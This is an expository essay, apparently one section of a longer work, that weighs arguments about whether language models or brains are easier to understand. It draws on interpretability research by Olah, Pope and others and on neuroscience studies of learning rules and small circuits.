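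Schone, Maimon-Mor and colleagues (2025), in *Stable cortical body maps before and after arm amputation*, studied three adults who were about to lose an arm. They scanned each person's brain twice before the operation and several times afterwards, for up to five years. After the operation, the participants tried to move the fingers of the missing hand, which they could still feel. A program trained on the earlier scans to tell which finger was moving could also identify these phantom movements. It was right 67 per cent of the time for the person followed for five years and about 90 per cent for the other two, all well above chance. The lip area stayed where it was, although older theories predicted that it would spread into the unused hand area.

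Older evidence pointed the other way. According to *Implications of CI therapy for visual deficit training*, researchers once thought that cortical maps could shift by at most about 2 millimetres. Then a study of monkeys with no feeling in one limb found that the face had apparently taken over the limb's whole cortical area, a shift of 10 to 14 millimetres. Schone and colleagues suspect that the method was at fault, because a monkey cannot report a phantom hand, and researchers who can test only the remaining body parts will assign the hand area to whichever part produces the strongest response there.

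Evidence from brain tumours is harder to reconcile with Helm-Burger's claim. *Motor Functional Reorganization Is Triggered by Tumor Infiltration* (2020) found that control of movement can shift to a different fold of the cortex after repeated surgery, or when tumour cells invade the main motor area. According to the paper, this may apply only to slowly progressing disease. The philosophy paper *Context-sensitive computational mechanistic explanation in cognitive neuroscience* (2022) points out that a patient who recovers an ability may be using a different mental strategy, in which case no area has taken over the lost computation. On balance, Helm-Burger's claim looks right for most adult brains.

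The positions of parts are much less fixed in trained networks than in brains. In the counting network for the hallway light, h₁ and h₂ can swap places without changing the output, as long as each keeps its own weights. A layer of n such units has n! equivalent arrangements (3,628,800 for ten units), and training can reach any of them from different random starts. The layers do run in a fixed order, so within a single pass, a step that uses another step's result has to come in a later layer. But no atlas gives the position of a particular unit in every language model, as a brain atlas does for the substantia nigra.

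### What a map of regions leaves out

A map of brain regions gives a good deal of understanding in the structure and task senses but little in the algorithm sense, because knowing where a function is located is different from knowing how the brain computes it. A programmer might know which part of a computer's memory holds a chess engine's scoring rule without knowing what the rule is. The researcher who posts as neuralreckoning (2025) also found, in work with Gabriel Béna, that a network's physical modules need not correspond to specialized functions.

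An experiment on ferrets makes it even harder to infer a brain region's algorithm from its location. Researchers rerouted fibres from the eyes of newborn ferrets so that visual signals reached the auditory cortex. The auditory cortex developed a map of line orientations like the one in normal visual cortex, and the grown ferrets used this rewired cortex to detect light. The ferrets largely lost that ability when the researchers destroyed it. Makin and Krakauer deny that this was real reorganization, because detecting a signal is a generic computation that the auditory cortex could already do. But if auditory and visual cortex do similar things to whatever input they get, a region's name is even weaker evidence of its algorithm.

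Limited rewiring is also weak evidence for this view. Another participant in the debate replied to Helm-Burger that an artificial network's wiring is completely fixed, yet it can learn a huge variety of functions by changing only the strengths of its connections. The swap between h₁ and h₂ also gives some support to each side. It changes where a step happens but not the algorithm, so a researcher who understands the algorithm in one model at least knows what to look for in the next.

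Brains also vary in the details of what they learn, as smell in mice shows. *Development and Organization of the Evolutionarily Conserved Three-Layered Olfactory Cortex* describes a precise map at the first stage, where all the sensory neurons with the same type of receptor send their fibres to the same two spots. At the next stage, in the piriform cortex, each odour activates a sparse and apparently random scatter of neurons, which suggests that mice learn these patterns from experience. According to *A Critique of Olfactory Objects*, the patterns follow no standard layout. They also drift over a few days within one animal, as *Acquisition of non-olfactory encoding improves odour discrimination in olfactory cortex* (2024) notes. A scientist who had found the neurons that respond to banana in one mouse could not use their locations to find the equivalent neurons in another, and might have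 to search again in the same mouse a few days later.

People's brains vary at a fine scale as well. Haxby, Guntupalli and colleagues (2020), in *Hyperalignment*, start from the finding that different brains encode the same information in different local patterns. Suppose several people watch the same film in a scanner. The data from person i form a grid of numbers Bᵢ, with a row for each moment of the film and a column for each small volume of cortex. The method looks for a rotation Rᵢ for each person that brings everyone's rows as close together as possible:

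minimize Σᵢ ‖BᵢRᵢ − M‖, where M is the average of all the BᵢRᵢ

A rotation mixes the columns but keeps the distances between rows. If two scenes produce similar patterns in a person's brain and a third produces a very different one, the rotation preserves this. These distances are much the same from person to person, although the places that carry the information differ. Haxby and colleagues conclude that brains have the information in common, and that the properties of each small location are secondary. They mention that the method also works on artificial networks, so at this scale brains and artificial networks differ less than Helm-Burger's example suggests.

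The anatomical argument is therefore stronger for brain structure laid down by genes than for what a person learns. A transformer's closest equivalent to that inherited structure is its architecture, which engineers already know, so what it has learned is the part left to explain. 1a3orn thinks any system trained to predict all of human writing would be hard to interpret, because it would have to represent so much of the world. A critic in the comments objected that the structure of these models adds further difficulties, such as superposition, in which a network packs several concepts into the same units. Either way, a fair comparison would be between what a model has learned and what a person has learned, and neuroscientists do not obviously understand a person's learned knowledge better than researchers understand a model's.

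### Quintin Pope's alien machines

Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, argued from experiments instead of anatomy in *The Case for Radical Optimism about Interpretability* (2021). He asks readers to imagine that an alien has handed over a collection of AIs, some as clever as a rat and others as clever as a person, each trained on different data that no longer exist. Researchers have a few decades to study them with 1960s technology. They can't pause, copy or rerun an AI. They can put at most ten electrodes into each one, and every electrode is much bigger than the circuits around it, so it can only measure or change their average activity.

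Neuroscientists worked under these conditions, and by the 1960s they had found places in the brains of rats and people where an electric current acted as a reward. Judging by the state of AI interpretability in 2021, one would have expected them to get almost nowhere. Pope infers that brains must be much more interpretable than artificial networks were when he wrote. Evolution didn't select brains for interpretability, so he thinks engineers who aim for it should be able to build AI that is even easier to interpret than brains.

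He suggests several reasons why brains might be easier to understand. Their connections are sparser, and long or widespread computations use more energy, which may keep each computation in one place. He also points to dropout, a training method that switches off a random share of a network's units at each step. If the share is 10 per cent, a network that stores the concept "tree" in one unit loses it in one step in ten. If it stores a copy in each of three units, it loses all three in only one step in a thousand (0.1³). Networks therefore do better under dropout if they spread concepts out, which makes the concepts harder to find.

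Pope's conclusion depends on his definition of "interpretable", which has two senses. In the algorithm sense, it means being able to "abstractly understand the algorithms a system implements". In the control sense, it means being able to change the system's internal states with useful and predictable effects. The electrode experiments are evidence of interpretability in the control sense. A researcher can find a spot where current is rewarding without knowing how the brain works out that food is worth having. Reward may also be an unusually easy target. If many neighbouring neurons carry roughly the same signal, an imprecise electrode is enough to produce reward, but it would be little use for studying how a brain represents the meaning of a sentence.

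Two years later Pope himself separated the two senses of "understood". In a reply to Soares under *Quick takes on "AI is easy to control"*, he wrote that optimizing a system with full access to its insides gives better control, even if the person doing it has no idea how the system works. The gap that impressed him in 2021 has narrowed. Researchers have since corrected a language model's belief that 9.11 is bigger than 9.9 by suppressing a few groups of activations, and Yudkowsky applauded the demonstration.

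Pope also admits that publication bias and overselling probably explain part of why brains seem better understood, and that more total effort has gone into studying brains than language models.

### Effort, totals and shares

Yudkowsky and Soares also concede that neuroscience is much older than AI interpretability and has received far more money. They guess that in early 2025 interpretability had about 0.1 per cent as many people as the work of making AI more capable, and 0.01 per cent as much funding. They still think interpretability's slow progress suggests that the problem is hard.

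Brains may be easier to understand than language models, but the size of neuroscience's lead can't establish that. Suppose neuroscientists had done a thousand times as much work as language model researchers and learned a hundred times as much. Each year of work on language models would then have taught researchers ten times as much as a year of work on brains, and brains would look like the harder subject. Nobody has measured either ratio. Large budgets have also not made brains easy to repair. In an interview with Middlebrooks (2025), *Nicole Rust on her new book, 'Elusive Cures'*, Rust, a neuroscientist, recalls the head of a research agency saying that 13 years and $20 billion of neuroscience "did not move the needle" for people with mental disorders.

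"Neuroscientists know more" can also mean either that they know more in total or that they know a larger share of what there is to know. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, which makes 860 trillion connections at Marr's ratio of ten thousand per cell. Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model from Meta, has eight billion weights, roughly a hundred thousand times fewer. If neuroscientists had explained a thousand times as many connections as researchers had explained weights in Llama, their share would still be about a hundred times smaller. Compared with a model that has a trillion weights, the same lead would give neuroscientists a slightly larger share. Connections are a crude unit, and counting behaviours or algorithms could give a different answer.

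After more than a century of anatomy, physiology and medicine, neuroscientists very probably know more in total about brains than researchers know about language models. That knowledge is spread over thousands of specialists. In *If we already understood the brain, would we even know it?*, the psychologist Tal Yarkoni doubts that what scientists collectively know about the brain is closely related to what any one of them knows. A field could keep collecting facts about the brain without any of its members understanding it much better.

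## The view that language models are easier to understand than brains

People who study the insides of neural networks often think neuroscientists have the harder job. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts (2025) argues that networks should be much easier to understand than biological systems because networks are closed, deterministic, and designed and built by people. The fact that people built them helps less than Potts suggests, since nobody chose the weights by hand. But it is easier to run experiments on a closed system that repeats its results exactly.

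Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic who helped establish this kind of research, gave a more detailed argument in *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021), which lists six advantages he has over neuroscientists. He was writing mostly about networks that recognize images, so not all six apply equally well to language models.

### Olah's six advantages

Neuroscientists can record only some of an animal's neurons, and only in response to a limited number of stimuli. Olah can record how every unit in a network responds to millions of images. The recordings contain no noise, and the units don't fatigue. He can also return to the same units later for more measurements.

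Olah also has the model's weights. He points out that neuroscientists can't tell from a connectome alone whether a connection excites or inhibits the next cell, or how strongly, though newer maps let them estimate some of this. The two networks for the hallway light would have identical connectomes because their units connect in the same way. Someone would need the weights to tell that one counts raised switches and the other detects patterns.

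Weight-sharing leaves fewer distinct units to study. The convolutional networks Olah studied, which process images, use the same detectors at every position in an image. The first layer of Google's InceptionV1 has 64 detectors, each repeated at 112 × 112 = 12,544 positions, so a researcher who understands those 64 understands all 802,816 units in the layer. Olah compares InceptionV1 with V1, the first area of the cortex to process signals from the eyes. Human V1 has about 150 million neurons. The early layers of InceptionV1, even if "early" is defined generously, have about 1,000 distinct units, which is few enough to study one by one.

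The comparison somewhat favors the network, because it counts thousands of copies of a unit as one but counts every neuron in V1 separately. V1 also has many cells that detect similar edges in different places, but they aren't identical, so a neuroscientist who has studied one can't be sure the others work the same way.

Olah's next advantage is that he can design an input to find out what a unit detects. Suppose a unit responds to photographs of dogs. It might detect a whole head, an ear, fur, or something that merely tends to appear alongside dogs. The researcher starts with an image of random noise and repeatedly adjusts it to make the unit respond more strongly:

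x ← x + η · ∂a/∂x

Here x stands for the image's pixel values, a is the unit's activation and η is a small step size. Everything in the final image is there because it raised the activation. If a complete head emerges, with eyes and ears in the right places, the unit detects heads. If only an eye emerges, it probably detects eyes. Researchers usually add constraints to keep the image from looking like static, and these can affect the result. Neuroscientists have tried something similar by training an artificial network to imitate a neuron and then optimizing images to excite the network. But such an image may contain things that excite the network and not the neuron.

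Researchers can edit a network exactly. Neuroscientists can switch some neurons on or off with light (optogenetics), but Olah can change any unit or weight in a network. Bau Lab's *Neuron Interpretation* describes an experiment on a network that generated pictures of churches. Silencing twenty units removed more than half of the tree pixels. Switching on "door" units made the network draw extra doors, but never in the sky. Olah also mentions a team that rewrote a large part of a network from scratch and inserted their version into a model.

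Finally, every laboratory can study the same network. Olah and his colleagues all know that unit 447 in layer 4c of InceptionV1 detects cars and can build on each other's findings about it. A neuroscientist who reports an interesting neuron usually loses access to it before long, because electrodes have to come out, animals die and neurons change.

### Which advantages apply to language models

Olah repeated much of the list in November 2024, in an interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Dario Amodei*). He added that researchers can undo their edits, and that they have connectomes for networks far bigger than the worm's. The advantages of complete recordings, known weights and exact edits also apply to language models, but the advantage of identical copies applies only when a company publishes a model's weights. Most researchers outside Anthropic and OpenAI cannot examine the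 internals of the models behind Claude and ChatGPT.

A smaller advantage of language models is weight-sharing. A transformer applies the same weights at every position in a text, so a unit does the same calculation at the fifth word as at the five-thousandth. But there are still many different units to study. Even Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers with 14,336 feed-forward units each, or 458,752 in total, and studying ten a day would take more than 125 years.

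Designing inputs is also harder with text than with images, because a word can't be changed gradually the way a pixel's brightness can. A vector halfway between those for "cat" and "dog", for example, matches no token. Researchers therefore often collect the real sentences that activate a unit most. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) describes how this method misled researchers studying BERT, an earlier language model. They found a convincing pattern in the sentences that activated one unit, but the pattern vanished when they used a different collection of text.

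### The Cosyne keynote

In March 2026 Olah presented his argument to neuroscientists in a keynote by video link at Cosyne, a large annual conference on computational neuroscience. He asked the organizers not to post the talk online, but a neuroscientist in the audience described it in a blog post, *What's going on in computational neuroscience nowadays?* (2026). According to the post, Olah asked the audience to help him understand language models. He argued that these models have neurons too and are easier to study than brains, and that if scientists can't figure out the models, they probably can't figure out brains either.

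The blogger thought Olah was right on the technical points. Researchers can freeze and reset a language model, and run far more tests on it than a graduate student could run on a mouse. But the blogger also thought Olah had misjudged his audience. When someone asked Olah an openly antagonistic question, people applauded, and some posted memes in the conference chat. Many of the people who wanted to study intelligence in general have already left for AI, and those who remain in neuroscience mostly want to understand animals. The blogger would still rather understand a worm than a language model.

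The hostility may have had little to do with whether models are easier to study. Olah had also said there were "two to three years" left to influence what AI does to the world, and the blogger found such statements self-important.

His claim that if we can't understand language models, we can't understand brains either holds only if models are easier to understand in every respect that matters. Brains may be easier in one respect, because their regions have fixed positions. Explaining how a worm with 300 neurons turns left is also a much smaller problem than explaining how a language model writes an essay.

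### 1a3orn on matrices

In *Giant (In)scrutable Matrices*, 1a3orn argues that nobody is likely to find a much more legible alternative to today's networks, because general intelligence probably requires a huge number of simple, connected units. As evidence, 1a3orn notes that all clever animals have brains of this kind, and that networks took only a few years to overtake the specialized systems programmers had spent decades building for tasks such as translation and speech recognition. 1a3orn admits that this evidence is not proof. But if the claim is right, language models should be compared with other large networks, not with hand-written software like Deep Blue.

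1a3orn calls matrices the easiest such networks to interpret mainly because their calculations are synchronous. A researcher can stop a transformer after any layer and read every number that the next layer will use. In a brain, the effect of a pulse depends on when it arrives relative to other pulses, and there is no natural point to stop and read everything.

1a3orn attributes most of the remaining difficulty to what the matrices have learned. Image networks build up from lines and curves to eyes and faces, but text can be about anything, including things that couldn't exist. Brains would be no easier to understand in this respect, since a person's brain also has to represent the world and is much harder to record.

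What a model learns probably does not fully explain how easy it is to understand. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, an OpenAI interpretability researcher describes training new language models with very few connections. The team could explain simple behaviours in these models with about half a dozen attention channels and units. In 2022, other researchers needed more than two dozen attention heads of 64 channels each, or over 1,500 channels in total, to explain a behaviour of roughly similar complexity in an ordinary model. Their explanation left out the feed-forward layers. Both kinds of model learn from text, so a network's structure must make some difference to this. The sparse method itself cannot scale to the largest models.

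### Access without explanation

Quanta Magazine compares the data researchers can get from a language model to a perfect map of someone's brain, plus an electrode for every neuron, but says these numbers "don't add up to an explanation". In *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, Olah similarly compares a network's weights to a compiled computer program, which people can run without knowing how it works.

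Researchers also can't try every experiment. The Transmitter's *Trading places* points out that, in the worst case, the number of silencing experiments needed to fully understand a network's circuits can grow exponentially with the number of units. A network with n units has 2ⁿ possible sets of units to silence. With 50 units that is about 10¹⁵ sets, which would take a computer about 36 years to test at a million per second. Real networks may be much easier than the worst case. The same arithmetic applies to brains, where each experiment takes far longer.

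Neuroscientists have already found that better recordings don't automatically produce explanations. Ba, Matias and Tolooshams (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability*, note that methods for recording brain activity advanced greatly over the past decade, but that neuroscience still lacks a theory of how neural computation produces intelligent behaviour.

Knowing the weights is less useful when units respond to several unrelated things, as many do. In the Lex Fridman Podcast interview, Olah imagined two connected units that each respond to three things. The weight between them could reflect any of nine interactions. His team has had some success with sparse autoencoders, extra networks that break a model's activations down into a larger set of features, with only a few active at a time. The method found similar features in two separately trained copies of a small model, and it also worked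 on Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's commercial models. But Olah thought the method was still revealing only a very small fraction of what was there. AI Frontiers adds that Google DeepMind cut back its work on sparse autoencoders in March 2025, after the autoencoders did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' requests.

Neurons in brains also respond to mixtures of things, so this objection shows that language models are hard to understand, but not that they are harder to understand than brains. In *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks*, Barrett, Morcos and Macke consider the representations in biological networks harder to understand than those in artificial ones because biological networks are substantially more complex.

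### Models that go out of date

Biologists published the wiring of *C. elegans* in 1986, and worms that hatch today have nearly the same wiring. AI companies replace their models every few months, but *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) describes interpretability as laborious work for human specialists. AI Frontiers cites a case in which DeepMind researchers spent months finding the parts of a 70-billion-weight model involved in a single task. Those parts performed worse when the researchers changed the task's format slightly. Olah's shared knowledge of InceptionV1 is also less useful once engineers have stopped using it.

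Anyone who keeps the weights can still study old models, but a better reply is that some findings apply to new models too. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, cite evidence that algorithms stay fairly consistent over training and across models of different sizes, even when the components that carry them out change. The OpenAI researcher hopes to use this continuity, and expects that a fully interpretable version of GPT-1, OpenAI's small model from 2018, would teach researchers a lot about making an interpretable GPT-2. It is unknown whether such lessons would keep carrying over from one model to the next, up to the largest.

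### Ease of study and present knowledge

Language models could be easier to study than brains and still be less well understood so far. Similarly, a chess engine whose code has just been published is easier to study than Garry Kasparov, but nobody has read the code yet, while Kasparov's games fill many books.

Soares says both that neuroscientists know more and that artificial neuroscience has significant advantages, and these claims are consistent. If neuroscientists have done a thousand times as much work as researchers studying language models, scientists would know more about brains even if an hour spent on language models taught 900 times as much as an hour spent on brains.

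Researchers still understand little about language models. Keller and Eisenmann found in 2026 that explanations typically covered only a narrow subset of a model's abilities, prompts or units. The OpenAI researcher writes that every existing method scores zero on the strictest tests the field can devise. *Can a Neuroscientist Understand an LLM?* argues that the verdict on how well they are understood should probably be the same for brains and language models. In both, researchers can find internal variables that track the outside world and can sometimes steer behaviour by changing them, but they cannot explain an outcome as precisely as a mechanic explains how turning a key starts an engine.

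If language models are easier to study, knowledge of them should grow quickly as more people work on them. Martin Wattenberg, who studies language models at Harvard, told Quanta Magazine in 2025 that the field was well ahead of where it had been five years earlier. Olah said in 2024 that the work was still really hard despite all his advantages, and inferred that neuroscience must be nearly impossible. A sceptic could infer instead that his list of advantages leaves out whatever makes language models hard to understand.

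## The view that we can understand how networks learn but not what they learn

In an October 2023 interview on the television programme 60 Minutes, Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who shared the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, said researchers have a good rough idea of what AI systems are doing. But once things get really complicated, he said, they don't know what is going on "any more than we know what's going on in your brain". When the interviewer, Scott Pelley, objected that people had designed these systems, Hinton replied that they had designed only the learning algorithm, which he likened to designing the principle of evolution. He said that when this algorithm interacts with data, it produces complicated networks that are good at doing things, but nobody really understands exactly how they do them (CBS News, *"Godfather of Artificial Intelligence" Geoffrey Hinton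 on the promise, risks of advanced AI*, 2023).

Like Zakai, Hinton thinks people understand a network in the construction sense but not in the algorithm sense. His comparison with brains could be wrong even if the rest of his answer is right, for instance if scientists know much less about how brains learn than about how networks learn.

### Tic-tac-toe, Go and balloons

In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* (2019), Lillicrap and Kording give a reason why the results of learning might stay obscure. A program that trains a network to recognize objects can be under 100 lines long, and students learn how it works in an ordinary course. But the trained network has millions of weights, and Lillicrap and Kording knew nobody who felt they grasped how it tells a cat from a dog. They think meaningful understanding has, at least so far, required a compact description. By their demanding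 standard, a useful description would let a programmer write an equally good network directly, without training it.

Some tasks have such a description. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, counting different orders of moves separately, but a player who follows three rules will never lose. Nobody has found a short set of rules for playing Go well. The number of possible Go games is more than 10 to the power 10⁴⁸. Even if games lasted 800 moves and players had only 100 reasonable choices each time, there would be 100⁸⁰⁰ games, or 10¹⁶⁰⁰. A rule that excludes half of them leaves about 10¹⁵⁹⁹·⁷, and it would take some 5,300 such halvings to reach a single game. Lillicrap and Kording add that people have long tried to distil Go into instruction books, largely without success. Any small set of rules leaves out a lot of information about how to play better.

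The size of a game is, by itself, weak evidence that good play can't be described compactly. In Nim, two players take turns removing any number of counters from one of several heaps, and whoever takes the last counter wins. Three heaps of a thousand counters allow more than 10⁹⁰⁰ games, yet a player can win whenever a win is possible by following one rule, which is to leave an even number of 1s in every column when the heap sizes are written in binary. Go also has a short recipe for perfect play, which is to search every continuation to the end, as in the definition of V(p) for chess, but no computer could finish the search. So "compact" has to mean both short and quick to use, and Lillicrap and Kording do say that nobody can compactly express the *instantaneous* value of a Go position.

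AlphaZero learned without outside data, so a fairly short program could regenerate its weights, given the same random numbers and enough computing time. That program is, in a strict mathematical sense, a compact description of the weights, but it would not help anyone understand why AlphaZero prefers one move to another.

Lillicrap and Kording's argument is stronger for networks that learn about the world. In their example, an adult knows that balloons are made of rubber or foil, that children and clowns often hold them, and that a famous song has red ones. Babies are presumably not born with this knowledge, and no general principle would let anyone work it out. People recognize roughly 30,000 categories of objects, and Lillicrap and Kording guess that a person knows more than a few bytes about each, possibly megabytes. At ten bytes per category, the total is 300 kilobytes, or about a hundred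 pages of text. At a megabyte each, it is 30 gigabytes. The estimate is very rough, but even a hundred pages is too much for anyone to keep in mind at once.

Attempts to shrink networks gave this view some support. Researchers could not readily compress networks that recognize everyday photographs to fewer than about 100,000 adjustable numbers, and people couldn't understand the compressed versions either. Lillicrap and Kording expect general systems to be even harder to compress, because they have to do what specialized ones do and more.

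Brains also learn from a complicated world, so the same argument should apply to them. The rules by which brains develop and learn may be much simpler than the brains they produce. Human DNA holds at most 6 billion bits, and Hinton puts the number of connections in a brain at about 100 trillion. That is about one bit for every 17,000 connections, too few for genes to specify each one. Lillicrap and Kording conclude that neuroscientists should ask less about how the brain works and more about how it learns to work. Someone mapping a connectome, for instance, would look for repeated wiring patterns that genes probably specify, and worry less about exactly which cell connects to which.

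But 6 billion bits is 750 megabytes, far more than a page of code. The weights of Llama 3.1 8B, at 16 bits each, take up only about 20 times as much. Lillicrap and Kording point out that DNA is highly redundant and that most of its 20,000 or so genes probably have nothing to do with brains, so the true figure may be far lower. Nobody knows how much lower, and the idea that the brain's rules are short enough to understand is still a conjecture.

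### Incompressible systems with understandable parts

Zakai hopes for a theory of networks that resembles statistical mechanics, which describes a gas through temperature and pressure without following each atom. Lillicrap and Kording had already questioned whether this would work for brains. The atoms of a gas are interchangeable and have short memories, whereas each neuron may be unique and may carry traces of events since the animal's birth. They accept that a rough model of something like eye movements could be useful, but deny that any compact model could actually work in a domain where the environment itself has no compact description.

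This claim is about whole systems, so it is compatible with understanding many of their parts. Suppose the chess engine's programmer adds a library of a million opening positions, each with a good reply that follows no pattern. Nobody could shorten the library much, so the engine as a whole has no short description. But its look-ahead procedure still fits on a page, and the programmer understands it as well as before. Researchers have found similarly compact algorithms inside trained networks.

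A short description of a method also need not list the facts that the method uses. Suppose a memory stores each fact as a pair of vectors, a key kᵢ for the subject (such as Paris) and a value vᵢ for the fact (such as being the capital of France). It adds all the pairs together into one grid of numbers:

W = Σᵢ vᵢkᵢᵀ

If every key has length one and is at right angles to all the others, multiplying the grid by a key gives back the matching value:

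Wkⱼ = Σᵢ vᵢ(kᵢᵀkⱼ) = vⱼ

This works because kᵢᵀkⱼ is 1 when i = j and 0 otherwise. If the facts are arbitrary, no description of W can be much shorter than a list of the facts, but one line of algebra explains how the memory retrieves any of them.

A language model is messier than this. A space of 1,000 dimensions has room for only 1,000 keys at right angles to each other, so if a model stores more, some of them interfere. The keys are also unlabeled, so researchers have to find out which vectors stand for Paris. Both are obstacles to understanding a model in the algorithm sense, but Lillicrap and Kording describe a different one, the sheer amount of information in the world.

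Their preference for learning rules also has a drawback. They are right that the training code is more useful than the weights for building a network to do a new task. But as with the hallway light, one training rule can lead to different algorithms, so someone who knows only the rule can't tell what silencing a unit will do.

Lillicrap and Kording say it may eventually be possible to understand a network that recognizes photographs, and they have no doubt that this would be easier than understanding a human brain. But they also mention features, such as strong modularity, that could make brains easier to understand after all. Their argument therefore supports Hinton's comparison less than it first seems to.

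### Was inscrutability inevitable?

If networks are hard to understand because the world is complex, no other design for AI would have avoided the problem. Steven Byrnes asked whether the programmers of a more legible system would have to write facts such as "tyres are usually black" into its source code. He was taking part in an online discussion of a 2022 tweet in which Yudkowsky had complained about AI made of billions of inscrutable numbers. If so, the code would become unreadably long, because some tyres are other colours and black ones stop looking black when they are muddy. If not, the code would have to define an algorithm that learns about tyres. That algorithm might be simple and legible, but so was the one that produced GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model.

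Byrnes then considered other things Yudkowsky might have meant. Replacing the matrices with a diagram of causes and effects wouldn't help much if the diagram had 175 billion arrows between unlabelled nodes. A much smaller model, with 175,000 numbers, might be readable. But an average adult knows 20,000 words, so the model would have fewer than nine numbers per word to represent everything the adult knows about what the words refer to.

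Some replies identified a weakness in this dilemma. One commenter pointed out that people might reasonably have hoped for a learning algorithm that stores what it learns in a known format. Even if it learned a billion concepts, too many for anyone to read, a researcher could look up any one of them and see what it does. Another compared the problem to computer security, where programmers can often prove that software is safe if they write it with the proof in mind, but proving the same thing about an arbitrary program from the internet may be hopeless. Others would have accepted an unreadable model of the world as long as the system kept its goals in a separate, readable part. Language models store both in the same weights.

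These replies have some force, but nobody in the discussion had a working alternative. Byrnes's dilemma shows that any capable system has to contain more than a person can read, but not that the contents have to be unlabelled. OpenAI's experiments with sparse models suggest that this depends partly on the training method.

### How brains learn is still disputed

Hinton's comparison is weakest on learning itself. Developers know a language model's training rule exactly, because they wrote it. The hard part of applying it is working out how much each weight contributed to the error, which researchers call the credit assignment problem. Networks solve it by backpropagation, which starts at the output and works back one layer at a time:

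δₗ = (Wₗ₊₁ᵀ δₗ₊₁) × f′(zₗ)

Here δₗ lists how much a small increase in each unit's input zₗ would raise the error, and f′ is the slope of the unit's response. The calculation gives each unit its own correction. It uses the forward weights Wₗ₊₁ in reverse, so a brain would apparently need return connections that match the forward ones. *Local processors* gives this as one reason backpropagation seems implausible in living tissue. Others still take the idea seriously. *‘Backpropagation and the brain’ realized in cortical error neuron microcircuits* points to neurons in people, monkeys, mice and birds that respond to mismatches, as neurons carrying error signals should.

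Mark Harnett's group at MIT tested whether neurons get individual corrections. Researchers normally don't know which neurons should fire more for an animal to improve, so Francioni, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Vectorized instructive signals in cortical dendrites during a brain-computer interface task*, designed a task in which they set each neuron's role. They picked eight or ten neurons in a mouse's cortex and split them at random into two equal groups. Activity in one group turned a striped pattern on a screen towards a target angle, and activity in the other turned it away. The mouse got sugar water if the pattern reached the target within 28 seconds. All six mice improved.

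The researchers compared activity near each neuron's cell body with activity further up its main dendrite. They fitted a line to predict the size of the dendritic signal, d, from the signal near the cell body, s, and measured what was left over:

r = d − (αs + β)

In the helpful neurons, r was higher while the error was shrinking, and in the unhelpful ones it was higher while the error was growing. A single signal broadcast to all the cells would have changed r in the same direction in both groups. When the researchers used light to activate cells that inhibit these dendrites, the opposing signals disappeared and learning broke down. MIT quotes Harnett as calling this the first biological evidence of such neuron-specific instruction in the cortex. The final version appeared in *Nature* in February 2026.

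The experiment does not show that brains use backpropagation. The signals tracked how fast the error was changing, not the error itself, and Francioni and colleagues say they might fit a rival algorithm, target propagation. The researchers don't know where the signals come from or whether the signals pass from layer to layer. They also haven't settled whether the signals change synapses or just help with the task at that moment.

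Jang, Flores and colleagues (2026), in *Synaptic Plasticity as a Function of the Temporal Derivative*, looked at single connections in slices of mouse hippocampus, a structure important for memory. The traditional rule, named after the psychologist Donald Hebb, strengthens a synapse when the cells on both sides are active together. Jang and colleagues tested a rule that depends on change:

Δw = x⁺y⁺ − x⁻y⁻

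Here x and y are activity in the sending and receiving cells, early (−) and late (+) in a window of a fifth of a second. Rising activity made synapses about 42 per cent stronger, and falling activity made them about 27 per cent weaker. Steady activity had no significant effect even when it was high, where a Hebbian rule predicts the most strengthening. A rule based on changes in activity can approximate backpropagation. But the slices came from the hippocampus of very young mice, and the theory is mainly about the neocortex.

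Other findings suggest that brains have several learning rules. In some hippocampal cells, a long-lasting electrical signal strengthens inputs that were active within several seconds of it, so a cell can start responding to a location after one visit. *The grand challenge in cellular neurophysiology* lists as open questions whether this happens elsewhere in the brain and when it outweighs Hebbian learning. UC San Diego's *Groundbreaking Study Uncovers How Our Brain Learns* describes a study of mice in which synapses on different parts of the same neuron followed different rules.

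Even the best-known theory of reward learning, that dopamine signals the difference between expected and actual reward, is disputed. The theory usually treats each pairing of a cue with a reward as a separate lesson. Burke, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, taught mice that a tone came before sugar water. With a minute between trials, the mice needed 94 trials on average. With ten minutes between trials they needed 8.8, so both groups took about an hour and a half, and nine-tenths of the first group's trials had apparently added nothing to their learning. *A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning* defends a version of the standard theory and proposes wiring that could carry it out. The two papers could be partly compatible if the brain computes the standard error signal but learns more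 from each reward when rewards are rare.

Hinton set out to understand the brain. In an interview transcribed by The Singju Post, he recalled that most theories of how connections change failed when simulated on a computer. He now suspects that networks have a better way of learning than brains do. On 60 Minutes he said that the biggest chatbots had about a trillion connections, a hundredth as many as a brain, but knew far more than any person. The comparison is loose, since a chatbot trains on far more text than anyone could read and a brain also has to run a body. If networks do learn in a better way, knowing exactly how language models learn may reveal little about how people do.

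## What has been explained in nervous systems

Neuroscientists can explain how some neural circuits work, even though they still disagree about how brains learn. They best understand small circuits that do one job. Their explanations are less complete for larger nervous systems and least complete for language, the human ability closest to what language models do.

### A rhythm in the crab's stomach

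The stomatogastric ganglion is a cluster of about 30 neurons that controls the stomach muscles of crabs and lobsters. One of its circuits produces the pyloric rhythm, in which muscles squeeze and filter food about once a second. Biologists can identify each type of neuron in this circuit and know which types connect to each other.

A pacemaker group of neurons fires in bursts without outside input. Each burst inhibits two other types of neuron, LP and PY. When the burst ends, LP recovers first and fires, which keeps PY quiet a little longer. Then PY fires and shuts off LP, until the next pacemaker burst silences both. The muscles therefore contract in a fixed order. Biologists understand this circuit in the structure, task and algorithm senses.

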